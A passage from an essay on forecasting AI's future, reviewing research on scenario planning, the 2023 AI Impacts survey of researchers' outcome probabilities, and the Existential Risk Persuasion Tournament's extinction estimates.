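The dates in the story look more plausible at the end of 2026 than they did at the start of the year. But we can't infer much about the endings from how fast AI is improving, because they depend on what a committee would decide and what goals a superintelligence would have. Research that runs 1.7 times as fast could lead to either ending or to a different outcome.

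## What happened when experts were asked to imagine many futures

An obvious way to correct for imagining only two futures is to imagine more. Consultants sell this exercise to businesses, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested it on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

The test was a small part of a study that ran for almost 20 years. In *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book, Collins explains that Tetlock had experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes of an event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, but their forecasts were barely better than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance.

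How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than how much experience they had. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, from "foxes", who combine many small ideas and distrust grand ones. Foxes forecast better. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the evidence justified lowering a probability from 80% to 30%, the typical fox would have lowered it to about 50% and the typical hedgehog to about 70%.

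### Canada's break-up and Japan's economy

Tetlock then had experts imagine many ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan's Bet On It review of the book, the experts started from a vague possibility and explored more and more specific versions of it. In one Canadian story, Quebec secedes and the rest of the country fragments, with the eastern provinces staying close to Ontario while Alberta considers closer ties with the United States.

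Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterward, their probabilities for Canada's possible outcomes added up to 158% on average. Support theory predicts this kind of inflation, which Hill also found among the planners searching for a lost hunter.

The experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, so their forecasts also became less accurate. Foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors, perhaps because they knew enough to make almost any story sound plausible. Hedgehogs dismissed the odder possibilities, which protected them from these errors.

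The total of 158% is a mistake whatever later happened to Canada, because only one of the outcomes could occur. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, since it depends on how history turned out. Quebec voted to stay in Canada in 1995 by a margin of about one percentage point. If a few more people had voted to leave, the foxes' forecasts might have looked more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

### What rescaling does to the answers

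The simplest repair for a total of 158% is to divide every answer by 1.58. Here is an invented expert whose answers rise to that total:

| Outcome | Before | After | After, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada stays together | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest holds together | 20% | 45% | 28% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

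The expert became more confident that Canada would stay together, but rescaling turns that rise of nine points into a fall of twenty. This is partly because rescaling answers that total 158% means dividing each one by 1.58, which reduces even an answer of 100% to about 63%. An expert who began with 70% on one outcome must therefore end up lower.

Rescaling would restore the original probabilities only if imagining scenarios had inflated all of them by the same proportion. The most likely outcome has the least room to rise, so the unlikely ones will usually end up with higher probabilities than they had originally, even after rescaling.

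Forecasting researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score. They take the difference between each outcome's stated probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), square each difference, and add up the squares. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. Because Canada stayed together, the invented expert scores 0.14 before the exercise, 0.36 after it and 0.38 after rescaling.

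The same arithmetic could make someone's view of AI look polarised. Suppose a woman gives utopia 10%, disaster 10% and everything in between 80%. She spends a day imagining the two extremes in detail and raises each to 35%, but sees no reason to lower the 80%. Her answers now total 150%, so she scales them down to total 100%. The two extremes together rise from 20% to 47%, although she has learned nothing that makes the outcomes in between less likely.

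### The scenario planners' defence

Scenario planners can reply that they aren't trying to produce probabilities. *Comparing Political Futures* describes the method as offering several possible futures rather than a forecast. A company that has thought about an oil crisis can respond faster when one arrives, even if it didn't know the odds.

The standard example of scenario planning is Royal Dutch Shell, an oil company that adopted the method in the late 1960s. Its successful response to the sudden oil price rise of 1973 made other businesses notice the method, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used it.

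In the most common version of the method, planners group the forces affecting an issue and pick the two groups that seem most uncertain and most important. They choose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which combine into four scenarios. A planner thinking about AI might combine fast or slow progress with AIs that people control or fail to control. Those four scenarios cover more possibilities than utopia and disaster alone, but all four are built from extremes, so none would describe moderate progress and patchy control.

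The best argument for leaving out probabilities is that they depend on what people know now. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues point out in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that someone may give an extreme outcome a low probability only because they know little about it. An "other" category makes a list of outcomes complete, but nobody can prepare for "other". Derbyshire and colleagues think risk assessors should name as many of the possibilities in that category as they can.

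This is a good reason to imagine many futures, but planners still have to consider probabilities. A government can take a cheap precaution against every scenario it thinks of. If it can't afford to prepare equally for mass unemployment, an AI-designed pandemic and an AI takeover, it has to decide which deserves the most money, which depends partly on how likely each one is.

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people with real decisions to make. At workshops for American transport agencies, executives and government planners judged whether to invest in particular roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario and then heard how the investments had fared in the others.

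In the first workshop, the experts gave 343 yes-or-no recommendations both before and after. They changed their advice or their confidence in it for 55% of these, and the share in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. Yet they were "highly certain" of 46% of their recommendations both times. In the second workshop, at a port, average confidence was 81% before and after. The experts also preferred more flexible ways of making some investments after seeing several scenarios.

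That fits the planners' claim that scenarios improve preparation, since flexible plans are useful when the future is uncertain. But there was no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone present. A day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds.

### Whether scenarios widen people's ranges

Planners also hope that scenarios will reduce overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, the range is usually too narrow.

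In 1993 the strategy researcher Paul Schoemaker published two experiments on how scenario exercises affect people's estimates. MBA students picked a strategic issue and estimated quantities such as a company's future profit margin or market share, with a 90% range around each estimate. After a scenario exercise, they gave wider ranges.

Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. Their psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may conflict because Schoemaker's MBA students were more familiar with their subjects and because he had no control group. Without one, we can't tell whether the scenarios widened the students' ranges or the students would have widened them anyway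 on a second attempt.

Schoemaker explains the benefit as one bias counteracting another. Vivid detail makes unlikely events seem more likely, which widens ranges that overconfidence had made too narrow. If that is right, the same effect could have helped Schoemaker's students and hurt Tetlock's experts. The probabilities of Canada's possible futures must add up to 100%, so the experts couldn't raise them all without contradicting themselves, as the students could when widening a range.

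Even a suitably wide range doesn't show whether someone's view is polarised. The wide and polarised views in the earlier table of five AI outcomes would both have a 90% range from very bad to very good. To tell them apart, we need to know how much probability is on the middle outcomes.

### An optimistic and a pessimistic scenario together

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) ran the closest test of offering people two opposite futures. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, they had 68 business students forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets. Everyone saw graphs of the previous 20 weeks. One group saw only the graphs, a second also got a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third got a strongly worded pair. In one pair, the economy might lift demand for a phone, or a dispute with a supplier might reduce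 it. Goodwin and colleagues deliberately left out a middle scenario to draw attention to the extremes.

They had generated the graphs by adding random variation to a constant demand of 125 units, so the ideal forecast was always 125.

| Forecaster | Average error (units) |
| --- | --- |
| Students without scenarios | 16.9 |
| Students with a mild pair | 24.3 |
| Students with a strong pair | 23.4 |
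| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The two opposite stories did not cancel out, but increased the students' average error by about 40%. They seem to have made students overreact more to the latest week. When demand was fairly steady, the correct response was not to adjust the forecast at all. But for every 10 units by which the latest week exceeded the average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units, and students with them by about 15.

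Goodwin and colleagues inferred from the pattern of errors that students used whichever scenario matched the latest week and discounted the other. The students rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5 on average.

Both kinds of scenario also left the students' overconfidence almost unchanged. Students estimated the chance that demand would be within 5% of their forecast, and in 402 of 408 cases the answer implied that demand varied less than it really did. Strong wording had much the same effect as mild wording, which fits the binary bias if people noticed only whether a story was good or bad.

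Someone who thinks of AI's future as either utopia or disaster might react to news in a similar way. An AI proof of a famous theorem could make utopia seem close, and a week later a report of an AI agent breaking into a government website could make disaster seem close. That person would swing between optimism and pessimism rather than hold a polarised distribution at either moment. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment on phone sales, in which students learned nothing new from the latest week, whereas news about AI is sometimes real evidence.

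The experiment also can't show that the problem was having only two extreme scenarios, because no group received a middle one. In a 1987 study by Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol, people who received an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario became more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

Seeing the best and worst cases together may also make each look more extreme. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming a particular scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts. Seeing it shouldn't have affected their answers, because how bad the worst case would be doesn't depend on how good the best case is. A person who reads about an AI utopia just before reading about an AI disaster might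 picture a worse disaster. The researchers didn't ask how likely the scenarios were in either experiment.

### "Probable", "plausible" and "surprising"

Scenario planners often ask for "plausible" futures because they expect the word to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would. Derbyshire had defended this practice on theoretical grounds in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Derbyshire and colleagues tested the wording on 264 university graduates recruited online, and they published the results in 2025.

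Participants looked at diagrams of what affects Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They also saw the current figures, 2,989 deaths a month and a median price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. Depending on their group, they were asked for values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". Whether the diagrams were simple or complex made no clear difference, so the table averages the results for both types.

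| Wording | Gap between high and low house price | Gap between high and low monthly deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |

"Plausible" produced slightly wider gaps than "probable". The difference for deaths could easily be due to chance. The difference for house prices was statistically significant, but only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. "Surprising" more than doubled the gap in both cases, though the figure for deaths is less reliable because a few people gave enormous numbers.

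These results weaken the claim that planners can avoid judging probability by asking about plausibility instead. If people treat "plausible" and "probable" as near synonyms, a workshop on "plausible" AI futures may leave them thinking each one is fairly likely.

Derbyshire and colleagues recommend asking for surprising outcomes instead. People would probably consider more extreme futures, since they would try to supply what was asked for, but it isn't clear that they would anticipate real surprises any better. The experiment didn't compare anyone's values with what later happened. The word "surprising" does have one advantage for AI workshops, because a participant who uses it to describe a future has already acknowledged that they don't expect it.

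### Training people to use scenarios

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test of scenarios, and this time the forecasters learned how to avoid the mistake his experts had made. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which five university teams forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments Tetlock's team ran during the tournament. In the first year, starting in September 2011, the team randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

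Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, writes that the training also covered best and worst cases.

Probability training taught people to begin with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. A forecaster who wants to know whether a prime minister will lose office this year could first check how often prime ministers lose office in a given year. The training also recommended averaging estimates from polls, models and experts, and warned against overconfidence.

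Overall, forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and forecasters with probability training were more accurate still. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better, for first-year questions that stayed open for at least a month. Each figure is the average across three groups: forecasters who worked alone, those who could see other people's forecasts, and those who worked in teams.

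| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

On these questions, scenario training helped mainly in the first week, when it lowered the error score by about 9%. That is a small gain, like forecasting 56% instead of 54% for an event that happens. By the middle weeks the advantage had almost disappeared, while probability training still lowered scores by more than 10%. Imagining more possibilities may be most useful before much news has arrived, though Mellers and colleagues didn't test why the benefit faded.

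In the second year the researchers dropped scenario training and kept probability training, which again improved accuracy. They also named the best 2% of first-year forecasters "superforecasters" and put them into elite teams.

The tournament shows that people can learn to imagine more futures without becoming less accurate. It doesn't show whether the warning about totals kept them accurate, because everyone who took the course received it. The tournament's forecasters also answered different questions from Tetlock's earlier experts and could update their answers as news came in.

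Questions in the tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days, and each had an answer the organisers could score. Someone forecasting how AI will turn out may wait decades for an answer. Probability training is also harder to apply to AI because people disagree about the reference class. Someone who compares AI with electricity will start from a very different estimate than someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species.

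## A survey that asked AI researchers to spread probability over five outcomes

In October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 AI researchers took a survey about the future of their field. One question asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which directly tests whether experts have polarised views. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, had run earlier versions of this Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in a journal in October 2025, when the opinions in it were already two years old.

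AI Impacts emailed the roughly 20,000 people it could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 each. About 15% took part.

### What the researchers answered

The question told people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. It then asked how "positive or negative" they expected the overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". The five probabilities had to add up to 100%. As examples of the two extremes, the survey mentioned rapid growth in human flourishing and human extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for the 2,704 people who answered:

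| Outcome | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The medians total only 75%, so the means better show how the group spread its probability. On average, respondents gave 32% to the two extremes and 68% to the three milder outcomes. An even split would have given the extremes 40%, so if partition dependence affected these answers, it probably raised the extremes' share above what the researchers really expected.

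Grace and colleagues also report individual answers, which show whether the average hides two opposing camps. They found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad". Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good". AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

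That conclusion is a bit too strong. About half of the optimists gave "extremely bad" less than 5%, and someone who gives "extremely good" 90% and "extremely bad" 5% is still a confident optimist. But the figures are evidence against the idea that there are two camps that each dismiss the outcome the other expects.

The 64% could include people with a wide view, who give each extreme 15%, and people with a polarised view, who give each 45%. The published figures limit how many can be in the second group. Of all respondents, 38% gave "extremely bad" at least 10%, and another 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. Those answers contribute at least 4.8 points to the mean (0.38 × 10 + 0.20 × 5). The mean is 9, which leaves at most 4.2 points for answers above those minimums. Each person who says 45% is 35 points above the 10% minimum, so at most about 12% of respondents (4.2 / 35) can have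 given "extremely bad" 45% or more. That 12% also includes any confident pessimists, so the polarised group could be smaller. If "polarised" means giving each extreme at least 30%, the limit is 21%.

So most AI researchers in 2023 didn't think utopia and disaster were the only likely outcomes. The question covered only futures in which AI eventually outperforms people at everything, and even then the average respondent saw a 21% chance that the effect would be more or less neutral.

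### Changes since 2016

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The median for "extremely good" halved between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues that used the same five outcomes and found medians of 20% for "extremely good" and 2% for "extremely bad". That suggests researchers lost some of their optimism after 2019, although a different team ran the 2019 survey.

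Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but researchers' opinions about its effects became slightly less extreme. The mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey added four venues to the two covered in 2022, but researchers from the original two gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

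### Three questions about extinction

Later in the survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause in the question | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
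| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second and third questions are both more specific than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, and the next 100 years are only part of the future, so neither question should get a higher probability than the first. Answers to the question with a time limit were slightly lower on average, but answers to the question about losing control were higher, with a median twice that of the first question.

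The doubling of the median, which looks like the conjunction fallacy, exaggerates the difference between the groups. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people saying at least 10% passes one half. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

The comparison is also limited because nobody saw both questions, so it can't show that any individual contradicted themselves. The longer wording may have reminded its readers of a danger that the other group overlooked, as it may have for the forecasters asked about Poland. Asking everyone both questions would be a stronger test, though some would notice the problem and adjust their second answer.

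Everyone also got the five-outcome question, so the survey does allow one comparison between answers from the same people. Extinction is an extremely bad outcome, so it should be no more probable than "extremely bad". Yet the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and between 14% and 19% for the extinction questions. A few respondents may have thought that AI could cause extinction before it can do every task, or that permanent disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad. But partition dependence would also produce this pattern, since it pulls answers towards 20% when there are five outcomes and towards 50% when there are two. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the different questions as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

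Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience an adapted version of the first question. Before the talk, the audience's mean answer was already three times as high as the AI researchers'. Kestin and Soares suggest several likely reasons. The audience had chosen to attend and came from a different population. The adapted question added a phrase about companies developing AI unimpeded and offered ranges instead of a blank space. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

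### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

The survey's largest wording effect was on predicted dates. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated the same for every occupation. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

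The survey's forecast date for full automation of occupations was 69 years later than its date for full automation of tasks, and the gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Because an occupation is a collection of tasks, full automation of occupations should come at about the same time as full automation of tasks, or earlier. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, they can do a surgeon's job. Mowshowitz, reviewing the results in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it a very large survey "full of contradictions".

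Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Fear of disruption seems unlikely to add 69 years. The other difference is that people in the occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. Listing obstacles to an outcome may make it seem further away, much as listing its causes can make it seem more likely.

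The five-outcome question described advanced AI in terms of tasks, and AI Impacts didn't test whether describing it in terms of occupations would change how good or bad researchers expected it to be. It might, because a researcher who imagines the 2040s may picture a very different world from one who imagines the 2110s.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even people who answered the same question about tasks gave different dates depending on its format. Half estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second.

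Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in all three surveys but don't explain it. Perhaps some people answer 50% when they have no idea. If they do so when asked about the next 40 years, their answer implies a 50% date 40 years away, whereas someone who has to name a year may well pick a nearer one. However, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used the same two formats to ask AI researchers and the public when AI will have experiences of its own, and found no significant difference between the formats.

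Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends against reducing the results to a single year. He combines the answers about tasks and occupations and puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That range describes the researchers' uncertainty better than 2047 alone does, but it also averages over a contradiction in their answers that more careful questions might have removed.

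### Alarmist questions and missing researchers

The survey's finding about extinction made headlines in January 2024, and some researchers objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

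He is right that this assumption affects how we should read the 9% for "extremely bad". Someone who gives that answer but sees only a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist should put the overall risk from them at 4.5%. But the three extinction questions didn't include this assumption, and their mean answers were higher.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The question about losing control did outline a mechanism, and people who saw it gave slightly higher answers than those who didn't. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers take the risk seriously.

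The five-outcome question is fairly balanced, with two good outcomes, two bad ones and an example for each extreme. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She concedes that it's unclear what outcomes respondents had in mind for "extremely bad", since some wrote in dangers other than extinction. Of the 11 worrying scenarios the survey listed, respondents most often said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern (86%).

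Critics also suspected that worried people were more likely to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and guessed that busy senior researchers would be missing. She was partly right, since researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But 59% of those who did respond gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% of all respondents who did. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%. Mitchell also objected that the six venues didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics, which a higher response rate wouldn't fix.

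Grace's best evidence concerns people with little interest in the subject. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started it finished, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median answer to the extinction questions was still 5% among those who had thought about these effects little or very little, compared with 9% among those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal.

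This makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result, but a smaller bias could still have moved it. About 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" less than 5%. If 52% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. It might fall only to 3% or 4%, which would still be a lot for an outcome like extinction. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

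Some critics have pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that spends heavily on reducing risks from AI. Grace replies that this sort of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. A separate doubt is whether people who write "5%" mean something far smaller.

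### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The 2023 survey and the one Sandle covers asked different people different questions, but the 2023 answers are probably a poor guide to what AI researchers think at the end of 2026.

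## A forecasting tournament on human extinction

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Tetlock and several colleagues asked 169 people how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100. Participants had four months, from June to October 2022, while the AI researchers in Grace's survey spent about a quarter of an hour answering. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, explains the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

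About half of the participants were superforecasters identified in Tetlock's earlier research. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, whereas Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Morris's figures are probably right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

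Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that each contained both groups. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, and explained their reasoning, writing more than five million words in total.

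The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this slow feedback as a basic problem with using tournaments to study extinction. The organisers instead gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. They also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. On the long-range questions, they paid people for correctly predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

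An earlier experiment had tested that last idea by asking 1,500 members of the public short-range questions. A third of them earned nothing, a third earned money for accuracy and a third earned money for matching superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. But paying people to match a group also rewards them for repeating its mistakes, and nobody knows how good superforecasters are at predicting events in 2100. The published medians mostly come from a separate, unpaid question that asked people what they themselves believed.

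| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject. A catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the world's population died within five years. Extinction meant a fall to about 5,000 survivors, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. A reader commenting on Morris's post suspects that many forecasters were picturing a slightly smaller loss, which would be much more likely.

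The two groups agreed about the risk from natural causes, where there is a long record, so the experts weren't just more worried about everything. The groups disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI.

The medians of 3% and 0.38% are far below the 45% that a person with a polarised view might give to disaster, but individual estimates varied widely. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between about 0.1% and near certainty. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate of extinction from AI was 100 billion times the lowest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that most of the zeros came from superforecasters, and suggests that they meant "astronomically low" rather than impossible.

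The experts were also volunteers. About 500 people applied to take part, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. According to figures quoted in the comments on Morris's post, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect who signed up.

### Four months of argument

The organisers had expected debate to bring the two sides together. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

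Even that may overstate how many minds changed, because many participants dropped out. A reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. The tournament would instead understate how much debate can change minds if the most open-minded participants left.

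Some of the arguments made no progress. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. The format also slowed the debate. One participant wrote that a single early forecast took about 90 minutes, and that replies often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details.

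The institute then tried a more intensive version with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, understood each other's arguments by the end, but they hardly changed their estimates. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. They expected the answer to the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

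Yet both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years, and included disasters that kill half of humanity and leave the rest much worse off, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Despite their 0.1% estimate, the sceptics seem to have thought that AI was dangerous, but not for a long time.

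### Extreme answers about distant dates

In the tournament's journal paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people who believed strongly in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other participants' long-range AI forecasts would be.

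Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence supporting what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed if they're wrong. A forecaster may look foolish in 2025 for predicting disaster by 2024, but probably won't live to see whether a prediction about 2100 was right.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask the same question while varying how soon people expect feedback. Even without bias, someone who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2050 should give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100. Karger himself notes that an exponential curve looks almost flat at the start, so people who expect very different futures can agree about the next two years. Small differences also have more time to grow by 2100. Sceptics who give extinction a one-in-a-million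 chance are just as safe from embarrassment.

The institute also reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This result may not support the lower numbers, because if people tend to assume that others think as they do, whoever holds the most typical view will predict the group best, whether or not that view is right.

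Participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about engineered diseases and nuclear war. This could be reasonable, since advanced AI might make both more likely. It could also mean that how likely a person thinks an AI disaster is depends partly on a general feeling about how fragile the world is.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates online. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

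In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same group ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Median answer | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", with examples |
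| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

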